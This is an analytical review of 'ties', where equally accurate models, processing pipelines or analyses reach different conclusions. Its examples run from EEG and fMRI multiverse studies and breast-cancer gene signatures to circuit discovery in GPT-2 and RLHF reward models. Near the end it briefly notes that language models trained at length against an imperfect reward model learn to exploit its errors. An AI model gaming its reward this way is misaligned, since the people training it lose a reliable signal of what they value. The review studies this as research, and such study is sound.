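Stability concerns how closely different models' measurements agree, whereas robustness concerns how one model responds to changes in its inputs. Stability also limits how much the models' findings can differ, which equal accuracy doesn't. If two models use the same scale and their measurements differ by at most $\delta$ in every case, the group differences they report can't be more than $2\delta$ apart. But stable models can all be wrong in the same way, and the definition doesn't specify how closely they must agree.

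To show that ordinary tests can miss instability, Žliobaitė built two linear models that estimate air temperature from an air-quality station's readings. Both used absolute and relative humidity. Model A also used sensors for carbon monoxide and nitrogen oxides, while model B used sensors for non-methane hydrocarbons and nitrogen dioxide. She trained them on the first 60% of the records, skipped the next 20% and tested them on the rest. The two models had similar errors, their prediction intervals were about equally reliable, and they deteriorated at a similar rate when she added noise to the inputs. But the gap between their estimates varied systematically with the true temperature. Žliobaitė concludes that the procedure does not define a stable measurement of temperature, and that the disagreement alone does not show which model is at fault.

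At best, the demonstration shows that two equally accurate sets of sensors can disagree. It uses one dataset, one split in time and two sets of sensors that she chose because both predict temperature well while relying on different signals. She doesn't report how many other sets would tie or how often they would disagree, and she plots the pattern but gives no measure of its size.

The shared inputs also make the example less troubling than it looks. Relative humidity is absolute humidity divided by the most water vapour that air can hold at its current temperature, so the two humidity readings together nearly determine the temperature. That relation is curved but both models are linear, so they may disagree partly because they approximate the same curve with different straight lines. A better model could remove that part of the disagreement. Žliobaitė says temperature is identifiable from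 these data. The station also recorded the actual temperature, so a researcher could correct either model in the same way as the text labels. Neither remedy may be available for a latent trait.

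## How much do findings about brains and genes depend on processing choices?

Žliobaitė compared two sets of sensors, whereas neuroscience researchers have compared hundreds or thousands of pipelines at once, usually to see whether they give the same finding. Fewer studies also report how well each pipeline predicts, and only those can show directly that pipelines with tied scores disagree.

### One survivor among 245,376

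Researchers have debated for decades whether depression alters the balance between the left and right halves of the brain. Zhan and colleagues examined how much the answer depends on processing. They used two public EEG data sets, one from Malaysia with 34 patients and 30 healthy controls and one from China with 24 patients and 29 controls. They kept the 19 electrodes that the two data sets share and varied six processing steps:

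| Step | Options |
|---|---|
| Automatic cleaning with the PREP toolbox | off, on |
| Sampling rate | original, 250, 200 or 100 Hz |
| Filter | none, 0.1–40 Hz, 1–40 Hz |
| Reference | average of all electrodes, or an estimated neutral point |
| Artefacts | leave in, reject bad channels, or remove artefact components and outliers |
| Window length | 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 1, 2 or 4 seconds |

This gives $2 \times 4 \times 3 \times 2 \times 3 \times 6 = 864$ preprocessing pipelines. They applied 284 connectivity measures to the output of each, for 245,376 combinations.

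Each combination produces one asymmetry score per person, which is the median difference between each connection on the left and its mirror image on the right. Zhan and colleagues then compared patients with controls.

A combination had to meet two criteria. Significance required the patients' scores to differ from the controls' within each data set on a Mann–Whitney test, which compares ranks, after correction for multiple testing. Stability required the difference to have the same direction in both data sets across repeated resampling of the participants, and the relative order of the effects to agree too. Many combinations were significant in at least one data set, but only one, about 0.0004% of the total, met both criteria in both data sets. It used the squared cross-correlation as its connectivity measure.

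### What the low survival rate means

The audit is not direct evidence about ties, because Zhan and colleagues did not compare how well the pipelines predict depression. They say that the audit is not a performance benchmark. Its stability test also compares one pipeline's results across two groups of people, not two pipelines' results on the same people. A combination that fails the test may therefore have failed to replicate because the participants differed. For example, participants in the Malaysian data set were on average about eight years older, and the Chinese study excluded patients who had recently taken psychiatric drugs.

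With such small samples, most combinations would fail even if the effect were real and every pipeline measured it well. Suppose depression shifts the asymmetry score by half a standard deviation, which psychologists consider a medium effect. A test at the usual 5% level would detect it about 50% of the time in the larger data set and 43% of the time in the smaller one. The effect would be significant in both only about one time in five, and the correction for multiple testing lowers that further.

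There may also be no effect to find, in which case the null results are correct and the surviving combination is a false positive. Zhan and colleagues note that recent reviews found the best-known version of the hypothesis, which concerns alpha rhythms at the front of the head, to be weak or unreliable. If depression has no effect on asymmetry, an uncorrected test would give significant results in the same direction in both data sets with a probability of $2 \times 0.025^2 = 0.00125$, so on average about 307 of the 245,376 combinations would pass by chance. A stricter threshold would leave few or none.

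Repeatedly shuffling the diagnoses within each data set, rerunning the audit and counting the survivors could help tell these explanations apart. Zhan and colleagues don't report this baseline. The survivor also needs a test on a third data set, because they found it by searching the first two.

The percentage depends on which combinations are counted. Many are near-duplicates, because the 284 measures include eight ways of estimating a covariance and squared versions of all eight. Others are hard to defend. For example, a 0.1-second window sampled at 100 Hz contains only ten measurements per electrode and is too short for a full cycle of any rhythm slower than 10 Hz. Zhan and colleagues' use of the median may have had the opposite effect. They chose it partly because it is robust to outliers, but they also report that it gave more consistent results across the data sets than the mean.

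A different part of the audit gives better evidence that pipelines disagree. Zhan and colleagues correlated the asymmetry patterns that the 284 measures produced from the same recordings. The measures fell into groups, with similar patterns within each group but only weakly related patterns across groups. Two researchers who both reported "connectivity asymmetry" could therefore have described quite different things, whether or not either is related to depression.

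### When many teams analyse the same data

An audit by one team includes combinations that nobody would choose. Other projects give the same data to many teams and let each use its preferred pipeline. The best-known example used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood-oxygen changes that follow brain activity. In *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams*, Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues (2020) gave 70 teams the scans of 108 people who had made decisions about gambles. Each team tested nine hypotheses about whether activity in a particular brain region was related to some feature of the gambles, and answered yes or no to each.

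No two teams chose the same workflow. For one hypothesis, 84% of teams reported a significant result, and for three others only about 6% did. For the remaining five, the share was between 21% and 37%. On average, a fifth of the teams disagreed with the majority. Two teams picked at random would have reached opposite conclusions about a hypothesis roughly 30% of the time.

The teams agreed more closely before they turned their results into yes-or-no answers. Each team also submitted a map of the test statistic at every point in the brain, and many of these maps were highly correlated, even between teams that reached opposite conclusions. This can happen when similar statistics fall on opposite sides of a significance threshold. Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues found significant activity when they combined the maps. *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse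 analyzes* later used the maps of 55 teams to study how best to combine such results.

The counterpart for EEG is EEGManyPipelines. According to the project's final report to its funder, the Swedish foundation Riksbankens Jubileumsfond, 168 teams analysed recordings from 33 people doing a memory task, and again no two pipelines were identical. The report covers hypotheses about event-related potentials, the average voltage changes that follow an event such as a picture appearing. On average, 76.9% of teams agreed on whether these hypotheses were confirmed. The lowest possible majority on a yes-or-no question is 50%, so agreement was substantial but far from complete.

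Effect sizes differed more noticeably, depending mainly on the reference electrode and the cut-off of the filter that removes slow drift. Teams that did the steps in an unusual order tended to find weaker effects, but nobody knows the true effect in these data, so the usual order is not necessarily better. In *EEGManyPipelines*, a conference abstract from the same project, Cesnaite and Busch linked statistical significance to other choices: the length of the baseline period before the event, whether teams averaged over a time window, and how they corrected for multiple tests.

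A third project used functional near-infrared spectroscopy, which measures blood oxygen by shining light through the scalp. BIFOLD, a research institute in Berlin, reports that nearly 80% of 38 teams agreed on results for groups, and that agreement was greatest when earlier research strongly supported the hypothesis. The teams agreed less about individual participants, though better data improved agreement. The three projects' figures look similar, but they depend on which hypotheses the organisers chose, because teams will agree more about effects that are either obvious or clearly absent.

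Teams can also agree on a conclusion while disagreeing about the measurements behind it. The Transmitter's *Eighteen teams analyzed the same neurophysiology dataset—and got wildly different answers* describes a hackathon in March 2026 at which teams analysed electrode recordings from three brain areas in 18 mice. One question was which area had the most sharp-wave ripples, which are brief bursts of fast activity. Twelve of 17 teams found no difference between the areas, but some had detected almost no ripples anywhere and others up to ten per minute in each area.

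Teams at the hackathon largely agreed on a question about decoding (predicting something from brain activity), but split almost evenly among the possible answers when asked which pair of brain areas had the strongest directed connectivity. Teams at a similar event in 2025 had split the same way. The organisers suggest that most approaches to decoding converge because classification accuracy is a well-defined number. But they had deliberately left the questions vague, and "directed connectivity" has several meanings, so some teams were probably measuring different quantities.

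In these projects, both the analysts and their pipelines vary. Two recent studies instead compared the pipelines used to measure functional connectivity. *Systematic evaluation of fMRI data-processing pipelines for consistent functional connectomics* (Luppi and colleagues, 2024) evaluated 768 ways of turning resting-state scans into brain networks. It tested whether each pipeline limited the influence of head movement, gave similar networks when the same person was scanned again, and still detected differences between people and experimental effects. Most pipelines failed at least one criterion, but some met all of them across several data sets. *Benchmarking methods for mapping functional connectivity in the brain* (Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared 239 connectivity measures and found that the choice of measure changed basic features of the network, including which regions appear to be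 hubs.

Luppi and colleagues' result is more encouraging than the EEG audit, probably in part because their criteria did not require a contested effect to exist. In *HCP Multi-Pipeline*, Germani, Fromont and colleagues (2025) ran 24 common fMRI pipelines on data from 1,080 people and released the results for 1,000 groups of 50, which could help separate the effects of pipelines from those of samples.

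### Equal accuracy, different weights

Unlike these comparisons, studies that predict cognitive ability from brain connectivity report each pipeline's predictive score alongside its conclusion. The main purpose of such studies is usually to learn which connections matter, since better tests of intelligence already exist. Researchers often judge a connection's importance by its weight in the fitted model.

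Tian and Zalesky (2021), in *Machine learning prediction of cognition from functional connectivity*, tested whether those weights are reliable. They used about an hour of resting-state fMRI per person from healthy young adults. For each person, they correlated the activity of every pair of 376 brain regions, which gives 70,500 connections. They drew 400 unrelated people, split them in half, trained a model on each half and tested it on the other. They repeated this 100 times.

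Accuracy here is the correlation $r$ between predicted and actual test scores. Reliability is the intraclass correlation between the weights from the two halves, which is 1 if the weights are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. Chen, Ooi and colleagues (2023), in *Relationship between prediction accuracy and feature importance reliability*, repeated the exercise with 5,260 American children, about 2,630 in each half.

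Both studies used three linear models. Lasso sets most weights to zero, ridge regression shrinks the weights but keeps them all, and kernel ridge regression predicts a person's score from the scores of people with similar connectivity. The last column of the table uses a transformation explained in the next part.

| Target and model | Accuracy ($r$) | Reliability of weights | Reliability after transformation |
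|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary, 200 per half (Tian and Zalesky) | | | |
| Lasso | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.33 |
| Ridge | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.36 |
| Kernel ridge | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.39 |
| 16 cognitive measures, about 2,630 per half (Chen and colleagues) | | | |
| Lasso | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.60 |
| Ridge | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.68 |
| Kernel ridge | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.75 |

The three vocabulary models tie, since their accuracies differ by much less than the variation between splits. Even two ridge models fitted to different halves of the data predict about equally well but have weights that correlate at only 0.15. A researcher who mapped the most important connections using one half would get a very different map from the other.

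The main reason is that there are far more connections than people. With 200 people and 70,500 connections, an analyst can change the weights in at least 70,300 independent directions without changing a single prediction for the people in the training data. The solution a model reaches depends on how it penalizes large weights, and lasso and ridge regression use different penalties. Random seeds don't explain the disagreement, because when Tian and Zalesky fitted lasso and ridge models repeatedly to the same people, each model's weights were almost identical from one fit to the next, with an intraclass correlation above 0.99.

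The raw weights remained unreliable in Chen and colleagues' study, which had 13 times as many people in each half, although enough data would in principle fix this problem.

Many earlier studies had reported higher reliability because they compared weights across the folds of a cross-validation. In tenfold cross-validation, any two training sets share eight ninths of their participants, so they will give similar weights even if new participants would give different ones. Tian and Zalesky confirmed that this overlap inflates the apparent reliability.

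They also predicted participants' sex, which is much easier, with an $r$ of about 0.7. The reliability of the weights was 0.29 to 0.48, higher than for cognition. When they tested each connection separately, they found at least one significant sex difference in all 200 halves, but at least one significant link with cognition in only 24 to 36, depending on the measure. Testing an effect known to be real would have been useful in the EEG audit too, because it would show how many pipelines can detect it.

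Across 36 measures of cognition, personality and mental health, Chen and colleagues found that models tended to have more reliable weights for the measures they predicted more accurately, with a correlation of 0.97 for kernel ridge regression. But when they compared models within one of these domains, they found no clear relationship between accuracy and reliability. In the table, ridge regression predicts cognition best, yet kernel ridge regression has more reliable weights. Accuracy can therefore help a researcher judge which traits these data might explain, but it is a poor guide to which model explains them better.

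Pipelines can also tie because none of them predicts well. *Weak and unstable prediction of personality from the structural connectome* used the brain's physical wiring to predict cognition and personality. The correlation between predicted and actual scores averaged about 0.15 across pipelines for cognition but only 0.02 for personality. When accuracy is that close to zero, there is little reason to interpret any pipeline's weights.

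### Why a decoder's weights do not show where the signal is

Even perfectly reliable weights can be misleading. Haufe and colleagues (2014) explained why in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, with an example of two recording channels. In Chen and colleagues' version, a researcher predicts a trait $y$, such as intelligence, from two connections:

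$$F_1 = y - m, \qquad F_2 = m,$$

where $m$ is head motion, which is unrelated to the trait. The model $\hat y = F_1 + F_2$ is always exactly right. Its weights are equal, so both connections look equally important, but $F_2$ contains only head motion. The model needs it to cancel the motion in $F_1$.

Haufe and colleagues distinguish a decoder's weights, which describe how to extract a signal, from an activation pattern, which describes where the signal appears. To get the pattern from a linear model with one output, they multiply the weights $w$ by the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the features. Up to a constant, this gives the covariance of each feature with the prediction:

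$$a = \Sigma w, \qquad a_j = \operatorname{Cov}(F_j, \hat y).$$

In the example, $\hat y = y$, so $a_1 = \operatorname{Var}(y)$ and $a_2 = 0$. The transformation correctly assigns zero to the connection that contains only motion.

Transforming the weights also makes tied models look more alike. In the earlier example with two brain regions whose activity correlates at 0.99, the models with weights (1.21, −0.21) and (−0.21, 1.21) had equal scores and opposite interpretations. Their transformed weights are (1.00, 0.99) and (0.99, 1.00). This similarity follows from the guarantee for near-ties under squared error. If two models' predictions differ by at most $2\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ in root-mean-square, their covariances with any standardised feature also differ by at most $2\sqrt{\varepsilon}$.

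Chen and colleagues found this in real data. Correlations between the transformed weights from different kinds of models ranged from 0.63 to 0.97. The transformed weights were more reliable with 200 people than the raw weights were with 2,630. For the random forest, a non-linear model that averages many decision trees, the reliability for cognition was 0.76 after the transformation and 0.01 with a standard measure of variable importance.

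Some of this agreement comes from the transformation itself. If one model used only the first of the two brain regions and another used only the second, each with a weight of 1, their transformed weights would be (1, 0.99) and (0.99, 1). These patterns are nearly the same because the two regions are so strongly correlated, even though the models share no region. Brain connections are also strongly correlated with one another, so similar patterns from two studies don't prove that the same connections carry the signal. Relatedly, Chen and colleagues split the expected squared error of an importance estimate into two terms, variation between samples and bias. High reliability means that the estimate varies little between samples, but its bias can still be large.

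The transformation also does not distinguish causes from other associations. In the original chain $X_1 \to Y \to X_2$, the best model's weights were 2/3 for $X_1$, which affects $Y$, and 1/3 for $X_2$, which does not. If both variables are first rescaled to have the same variance, their transformed weights are equal. The transformation therefore helps to identify which brain features vary with the predicted trait, but it does not establish which of them add information beyond the others or which would change the trait if a treatment altered them.

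### Gene signatures with few genes in common

Cancer researchers ran into the same problem in the early 2000s, after they began using microarrays to find gene signatures, sets of genes whose activity in a tumour predicts how the patient will fare. Two prominent breast-cancer signatures, with 70 and 76 genes, had only three genes in common. The teams had used different patients, technologies and methods, any of which might have explained the small overlap.

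Ein-Dor, Kela and colleagues (2005), in *Outcome signature genes in breast cancer*, removed those explanations by using one data set and one method, the one behind the 70-gene signature. When they varied only which patients they used to select the genes, the lists still changed greatly, and many different lists predicted outcomes equally well. They gave three reasons: many genes are correlated with survival, the correlations are of similar strength, and they fluctuate strongly from one group of patients to another. A gene's place in the top 70 therefore depends largely on chance.

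Small samples are part of the reason gene lists disagree. In *Thousands of samples are needed to generate a robust gene list for predicting outcome in cancer*, Ein-Dor, Zuk and Domany (2006) estimated that two breast-cancer studies would each need several thousand patients for their lists to typically share half of their genes. Studies at the time typically had a few hundred patients at most.

A simple model explains how signatures with no genes in common can tie. Suppose that a tumour's rate of cell division affects the outcome, and that every gene's activity has a correlation of 0.3 with that rate and is otherwise independent noise. If a signature is the average of $k$ genes, its correlation with the rate of cell division is

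$$\frac{0.3}{\sqrt{0.09 + 0.91/k}}.$$

| Genes in each signature | Correlation with cell division | Correlation between two signatures with no shared genes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 70 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| 200 | 0.98 | 0.95 |

A single gene predicts the outcome poorly, but the noise averages out over a signature of 70 genes, so any 70 genes predict it about as well as any other 70. The signatures all show that cell division matters, but each gives a completely different set of genes to study.

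Venet, Dumont and Detours (2011) tested gene signatures on data from real tumours in *Most Random Gene Expression Signatures Are Significantly Associated with Breast Cancer Outcome*. Signatures unrelated to cancer, including one for the effect of laughter after a meal and one for social defeat in mice, were significantly associated with breast-cancer outcomes. So were more than 90% of random signatures with over 100 genes. When they adjusted the data for a set of genes linked to cell division, almost all of the association disappeared for both published and random signatures.

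The published signatures can still be useful for prediction, because a test that measures how fast a tumour is growing can help doctors choose a treatment. But researchers often find a signature of some process in cells or mice, show that it predicts survival in patients, and conclude that the process drives the human disease. A significant prediction adds little support for that conclusion if random sets of genes usually predict survival significantly too. Venet and colleagues compared 47 published signatures with random ones of the same size. Twenty-eight did not predict outcomes significantly better than the random signatures, and 11 did worse than the median random signature.

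## Does the problem arise when the system under study is an AI model?

Researchers who study brains or tumours have limited samples and see only what their instruments detect. Those who study an artificial neural network can record every internal value, change any of them and repeat the experiment at will, because the network is a file on a computer. Yet pipelines still disagree about how such networks work. Ties also matter when developers use a scoring model to train a language model, because equally accurate scoring models can produce different language models.

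### Explaining a network with a circuit

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the computations inside trained networks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that many researchers in the field hope to use it to detect and control harmful behaviour, but that it is unclear whether current methods are good enough.

A common kind of explanation is a circuit. The researcher treats the network as a graph whose nodes are its parts and whose edges carry one part's output to another. In a small network the parts are single neurons. In a language model they are usually attention heads, which move information between words, and MLP blocks, which process the information at each word. A circuit is a subgraph that is supposed to perform a particular task, and a full explanation also describes what each of its parts computes.

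Much of this research uses GPT-2 small, an early language model, and a task called indirect object identification. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary".

To score a circuit, researchers keep its edges and ablate the others, replacing the values those edges carry with zeros, averages or values from a different prompt. The circuit is faithful if the model still behaves as before. Researchers can measure this by the share of prompts on which the answer is right or unchanged, or by the KL divergence, which is zero when the circuit and the full model give every possible next word the same probability. The discovery method and its settings are the pipeline, faithfulness is the proxy metric, and the mechanism is the target.

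### Every explanation of a tiny network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough that they could search exhaustively for explanations. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes "exclusive or" (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Several combinations of simpler logic gates compute XOR, such as "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A".

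They first ran every possible circuit on its own and found 85 that computed XOR without error. They then looked for logic gates whose values consistently matched the activity of each neuron. The circuits had 536 such interpretations on average, or 45,543 in total.

Other researchers start with an algorithm and look for neurons that carry out its steps. They set one step of the algorithm to the value it would have for another input, make the corresponding change in the neurons, and check whether both give the same output. The share of matches is the interchange intervention accuracy. Méloux and colleagues tried two algorithms for XOR and found 159 ways to locate them in the network with perfect accuracy, including at least one for each algorithm.

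When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, even though they searched only the sparser circuits. No network had exactly one interpretation. Training a network to compute up to four gates at once reduced the number of interpretations, probably because the network had less spare capacity.

These counts overstate how much the explanations conflict, since the same algorithm in two places counts as two incompatible explanations. A network may do the same thing twice, which *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) calls overdetermination. Suppose neurons $h_1$ and $h_2$ both copy an input of 1 or −1, and the network's answer is the sign of $h_1 + h_2$. Each neuron alone is then a perfect circuit. We can't choose between them by preferring the simpler one, because they are interchangeable.

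A more informative experiment can test whether $h_1$ alone is responsible for the answer. If the input is 1 and a researcher changes only $h_1$ to −1, the sum falls from 2 to 0. The answer would have flipped if $h_1$ alone were responsible, so the better explanation is that the network adds the two neurons. The XOR network is a harder case, because two different algorithms passed every such test.

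### Two circuits with a perfect score

Large language models have too many circuits to list, but researchers can search for ones that tie on performance. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) identified one circuit for indirect object identification in GPT-2, then searched for another with a penalty for reusing edges. With all edges outside the circuit set to zero, each circuit still gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one on 100% of prompts. The circuits have 1,158 and 1,289 edges and share only 96, about twice the 46 or so expected if both were random sets drawn from the graph's roughly 32,500 edges.

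The circuits differed even without the penalty. In 20 searches that differed only in their random starting points, the circuits averaged 99.95% accuracy, but only 20 of the 6,560 edges found in at least one circuit appeared in all of them.

Part of the disagreement comes from the score. Accuracy on this task depends only on which of two names is more probable, and many computations can get that right. With another search method, the least similar pair of circuits shared 6% of their combined edges when the search was optimized only for the right name. When it was optimized to match the model's probabilities for every word, using the KL divergence, the figure rose to 34%. The stricter score therefore narrowed the range of circuits but still left more than one.

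The result also depends on how the task is defined. Chen, Jin and colleagues found a path of three edges that reached 87% accuracy alone. Removing those edges from the circuits they had already found cut average accuracy to 52%, and searches that excluded the edges found no circuit above 80%. The path looked essential, but when they split the prompts by the order of the two names and searched each group separately, they found accurate circuits without it. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) generalizes this procedure by grouping examples that the model processes in similar ways and finding one circuit per group, since a single circuit for the whole dataset may merge several mechanisms.

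More recent models show the same ambiguity, though not in every case. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, used two-step questions, such as naming the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. Yavuz copied the values of 12 neurons from the simpler question about the country, which often made the model answer "France" instead of "Paris". Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons and found that fewer than 12 were usually enough. In 17 of 28 cases across three models, two subsets with no neuron in common could each reverse the model's preference. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model had been less confident of its original answer and in four of the other 13, but Yavuz chose the confidence cutoff after seeing some of the results.

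Another of Yavuz's experiments shows how much the ablation method can matter. Setting 12 neurons to zero reduced a model's preference for the right capital by 27%, while doing the same to random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the 12 neurons' values with their values from questions about other capitals also had almost no effect, because the neurons have nearly the same values whatever the question. The model needs these neurons, but they don't seem to carry information about any particular capital. A researcher who only set them to zero could conclude that they store facts about capitals.

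### When analysts choose different settings

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured how often such choices change the conclusion. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document their general logic, and Mahale asked whether two competent analysts would describe the same model in the same way.

The study used GPT-2 small and indirect object identification, and varied seven choices:

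- how to score the importance of edges
- how to ablate them
- how to corrupt the prompts
- which metric to judge the circuit by
- where to set the threshold
- how to word the prompts
- which random seed to use when sampling them.

The options, all taken from published software, gave 15,840 specifications that ran, of which 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a claim about where the model does the task (early, middle or late layers) and how widely the circuit spreads (sparse, moderate or distributed). The most common claim, "early layers, distributed", came from 41% of the specifications. The next most common, "late layers, sparse", came from 28%.

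The flip rate is the probability that two randomly chosen specifications give different claims. If $n_c$ of $N$ specifications give claim $c$, it is

$$F = 1 - \frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c-1)}{N(N-1)}.$$

It is zero when all the claims agree and about 89% when nine claims are equally common. Mahale compared the discovered circuits with random sets of edges of the same sizes:

| Claim | Pairs compared | Flip rate, discovered circuits | Flip rate, random circuits |
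|---|---|---|---|
| Layers and spread | All | 73.2% | 67.7% |
| Layers and spread | Same number of edges | 27.5% | 42.3% |
| Layers only | Same number of edges | 27.1% | 38.2% |

When Mahale compared circuits of equal size, the discovered ones were more consistent than random ones, so the methods find something real about the model. The discovered circuits look less consistent in the first row because a large random circuit includes almost every part of the model and so always leads to the same claim.

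The 27% also combines circuits of very different sizes. Over half of the same-size pairs are pairs of ten-edge circuits, which give different claims 45% of the time. Over a third are pairs of 10,000-edge circuits, which never give different claims, but this agreement is uninformative because random circuits of that size agree just as well. Among pairs of circuits with up to 2,000 edges, the claims differ about 45% of the time.

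The study is weaker evidence about ties. It covers one small model and one task, and 52% of the specifications produced no circuit because none met the threshold. Almost every specification that judged circuits by comprehensiveness (how much performance drops when the circuit is removed) produced one, but only 22% of those that used sufficiency (how well the circuit performs alone) did. The circuits therefore passed different tests instead of tying on one score. Their accuracy ranged from about 51% for the smallest, which is close to guessing between two names, to 95% for the largest. The model may need a ten-edge circuit that can't do the task alone, so a claim based on that circuit needn't contradict one based on a much larger circuit. Chen, Jin and colleagues' two perfect circuits are a cleaner example of a tie.

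### Different circuits, same computation?

Circuits that look different may still compute the same thing. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this with a copying task. Each prompt contains a sequence such as A B C D, some other words, and then A B C again, and the model should continue with D. They built prompts from words of different frequencies and extracted 75 circuits from five language models.

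The circuits for rare and common words had different edges, but this may not mean that the models process these words differently. The edges that seemed specific to one frequency also improved performance on the others. In all but the smallest model, the edges shared by most frequency groups achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Even repeated searches at the same frequency gave different circuits. When Makou and colleagues trained small models to follow two different rules, their method detected the difference, so it can recognise distinct mechanisms.

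Mahale considers this the strongest objection to the specification study and tested it by comparing circuits prompt by prompt. On average, two circuits were both right or both wrong on 60% of prompts, which is barely better than chance (Cohen's kappa = 0.015). Mahale concludes that the circuits are not functionally interchangeable.

The test is less decisive than it sounds. Circuits that perform close to chance will have a kappa near zero whatever they are part of. Two circuits that are each right on 95% of prompts would agree on 90.5% of them if their errors were independent, and the largest circuits agreed on 92%. Their low kappa therefore depends on a few errors, some of which may come from ablating the rest of the model rather than from a different mechanism. Makou and colleagues' test would be more informative if researchers applied it to circuits that had all reached the same high accuracy.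 The two studies need not conflict anyway, since Makou and colleagues used one discovery method and mainly varied the words.

How much the objection matters also depends on the question being asked. Two circuits that implement the same algorithm in different places support the same answer about which algorithm the model uses, but different answers about where in the model to intervene.

Some methods make the results more stable. Makou and colleagues suggest repeating the search and keeping only the edges that most runs select. *Certified Circuits* (2026) offers guarantees that a circuit will stay the same when the examples used to find it change. Such methods make it more likely that two analysts will report the same circuit, but other circuits may still explain the model equally well.

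### Equally accurate reward models

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to give the answer they prefer a higher score. Developers then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The target is what people value, and the usual proxy metric for a reward model is accuracy, the share of new pairs that it ranks correctly.

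For *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained 25 reward models for each of several tasks and model sizes, varying only the random seeds within each set. For summaries of Reddit posts, the largest models had an average accuracy of 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. When two reward models with different seeds in their initial training each picked the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time. These disagreements were not just near-ties, because the answer one reward model scored highest typically got a much lower score from the others. The disagreement grew when the researchers trained a language model on one reward model's scores, because the language model's answers became less like those that people had compared.

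One remedy is to average the scores of several reward models, or to lower the score when the models disagree. Eisenstein and colleagues found that this helped, especially when the reward models differed from the start of their training. The remedy failed when all the reward models made the same mistake. For example, language models trained to write better summaries still learned to make them too long.

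Reward models can also produce different results when they rank every pair identically. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, explain this by the spacing between scores, which accuracy ignores. Suppose people prefer answer A to B and B to C, and a language model gives A and B half the time each and C almost never. The following reward models are both 100% accurate and use the same range of scores:

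| | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Reward variance | Push towards A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reward model | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Second reward model | 1 | 0.98 | −1 | 0.0001 | 0.005 |

Reward variance is the variance of the scores over the answers that the language model actually gives. Training changes the model's tendency to give an answer $y$ at a rate of

$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - \bar r\big),$$

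where $\pi(y)$ is the answer's current probability, $r(y)$ its score and $\bar r$ the average score. The push towards A is $0.5 \times (1 - 0.5) = 0.25$ with the first reward model and $0.5 \times (1 - 0.99) = 0.005$ with the second, which is 50 times weaker. For a language model that mostly answers B or C, the second would be the better teacher, since it separates those two more widely. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to improve the expected reward by a given amount grows at least in proportion to the variance raised to the power −1/3.

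Researchers tested the theory by training a language model with 2.8 billion parameters. A high-quality reward model stood in for human judgement as the "ground truth". They trained five more reward models on different mixtures of answers, and three of these models nearly tied on a standard dataset. They made a sixth by compressing the ground truth's scores without changing their order.

| Reward model | Accuracy, standard dataset | Accuracy, language model's own answers | Reward variance |
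|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of training prompts with the language model's own answers | 75.8% | 64.0% | 0.56 |
| 25% | 75.4% | 61.6% | 0.44 |
| None | 76.2% | 58.7% | 0.31 |
| Compressed ground truth | 100% | 100% | 0.11 |

The compressed model was perfectly accurate, but the language model improved much more slowly with it than with less accurate reward models. Across all the reward models, improvement in the ground truth after one pass through the data correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on the standard dataset. These correlations are rough because there were few reward models. The three that nearly tied also differed in their accuracy on the language model's own answers, so variance may not be the only reason their results differed.

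High variance isn't enough either. In a second experiment with four public reward models, the one with the highest variance was inaccurate, and its scores rose without a matching rise in the ground truth. The best reward model also depended on which language model it was training. High variance mostly helps by speeding up training. With longer training, the gains from an imperfect reward model level off and may reverse as the language model learns to exploit the reward model's errors. If developers instead generate several answers and use the reward model only to pick the best, the spacing of the scores doesn't matter, and Razin and colleagues show that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal.

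*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, likewise concludes that accuracy on new pairs does not guarantee good results from training.

### What preferences leave open about a reward

Even unlimited comparisons may not identify the reward. In the standard model of preferences, the probability of preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between their rewards, so adding a constant $C(x)$ to the reward of every answer to prompt $x$ has no observable effect. The constant doesn't matter when choosing between answers to the same prompt. But if several reward models have different constants, the median or minimum of their scores is meaningless, so Eisenstein and colleagues added a small training penalty that keeps the scores close to zero.

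Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out what different kinds of data leave open when an agent takes many steps. Let $R(s,a,s')$ be the reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$ and reaching state $s'$, and let future rewards count for less by a factor $\gamma$ per step. For any function $\Phi$ of the state, the reward

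$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

has the same optimal behaviour. Over a long sequence, each added term cancels with one from the next step, and only $-\Phi$ of the starting state remains. If $\Phi$ is the same in every starting state, comparisons of complete sequences cannot distinguish $R$ from $R'$. The reward is not identifiable, but the best behaviour is the same under both, so the ambiguity does no harm in that environment.

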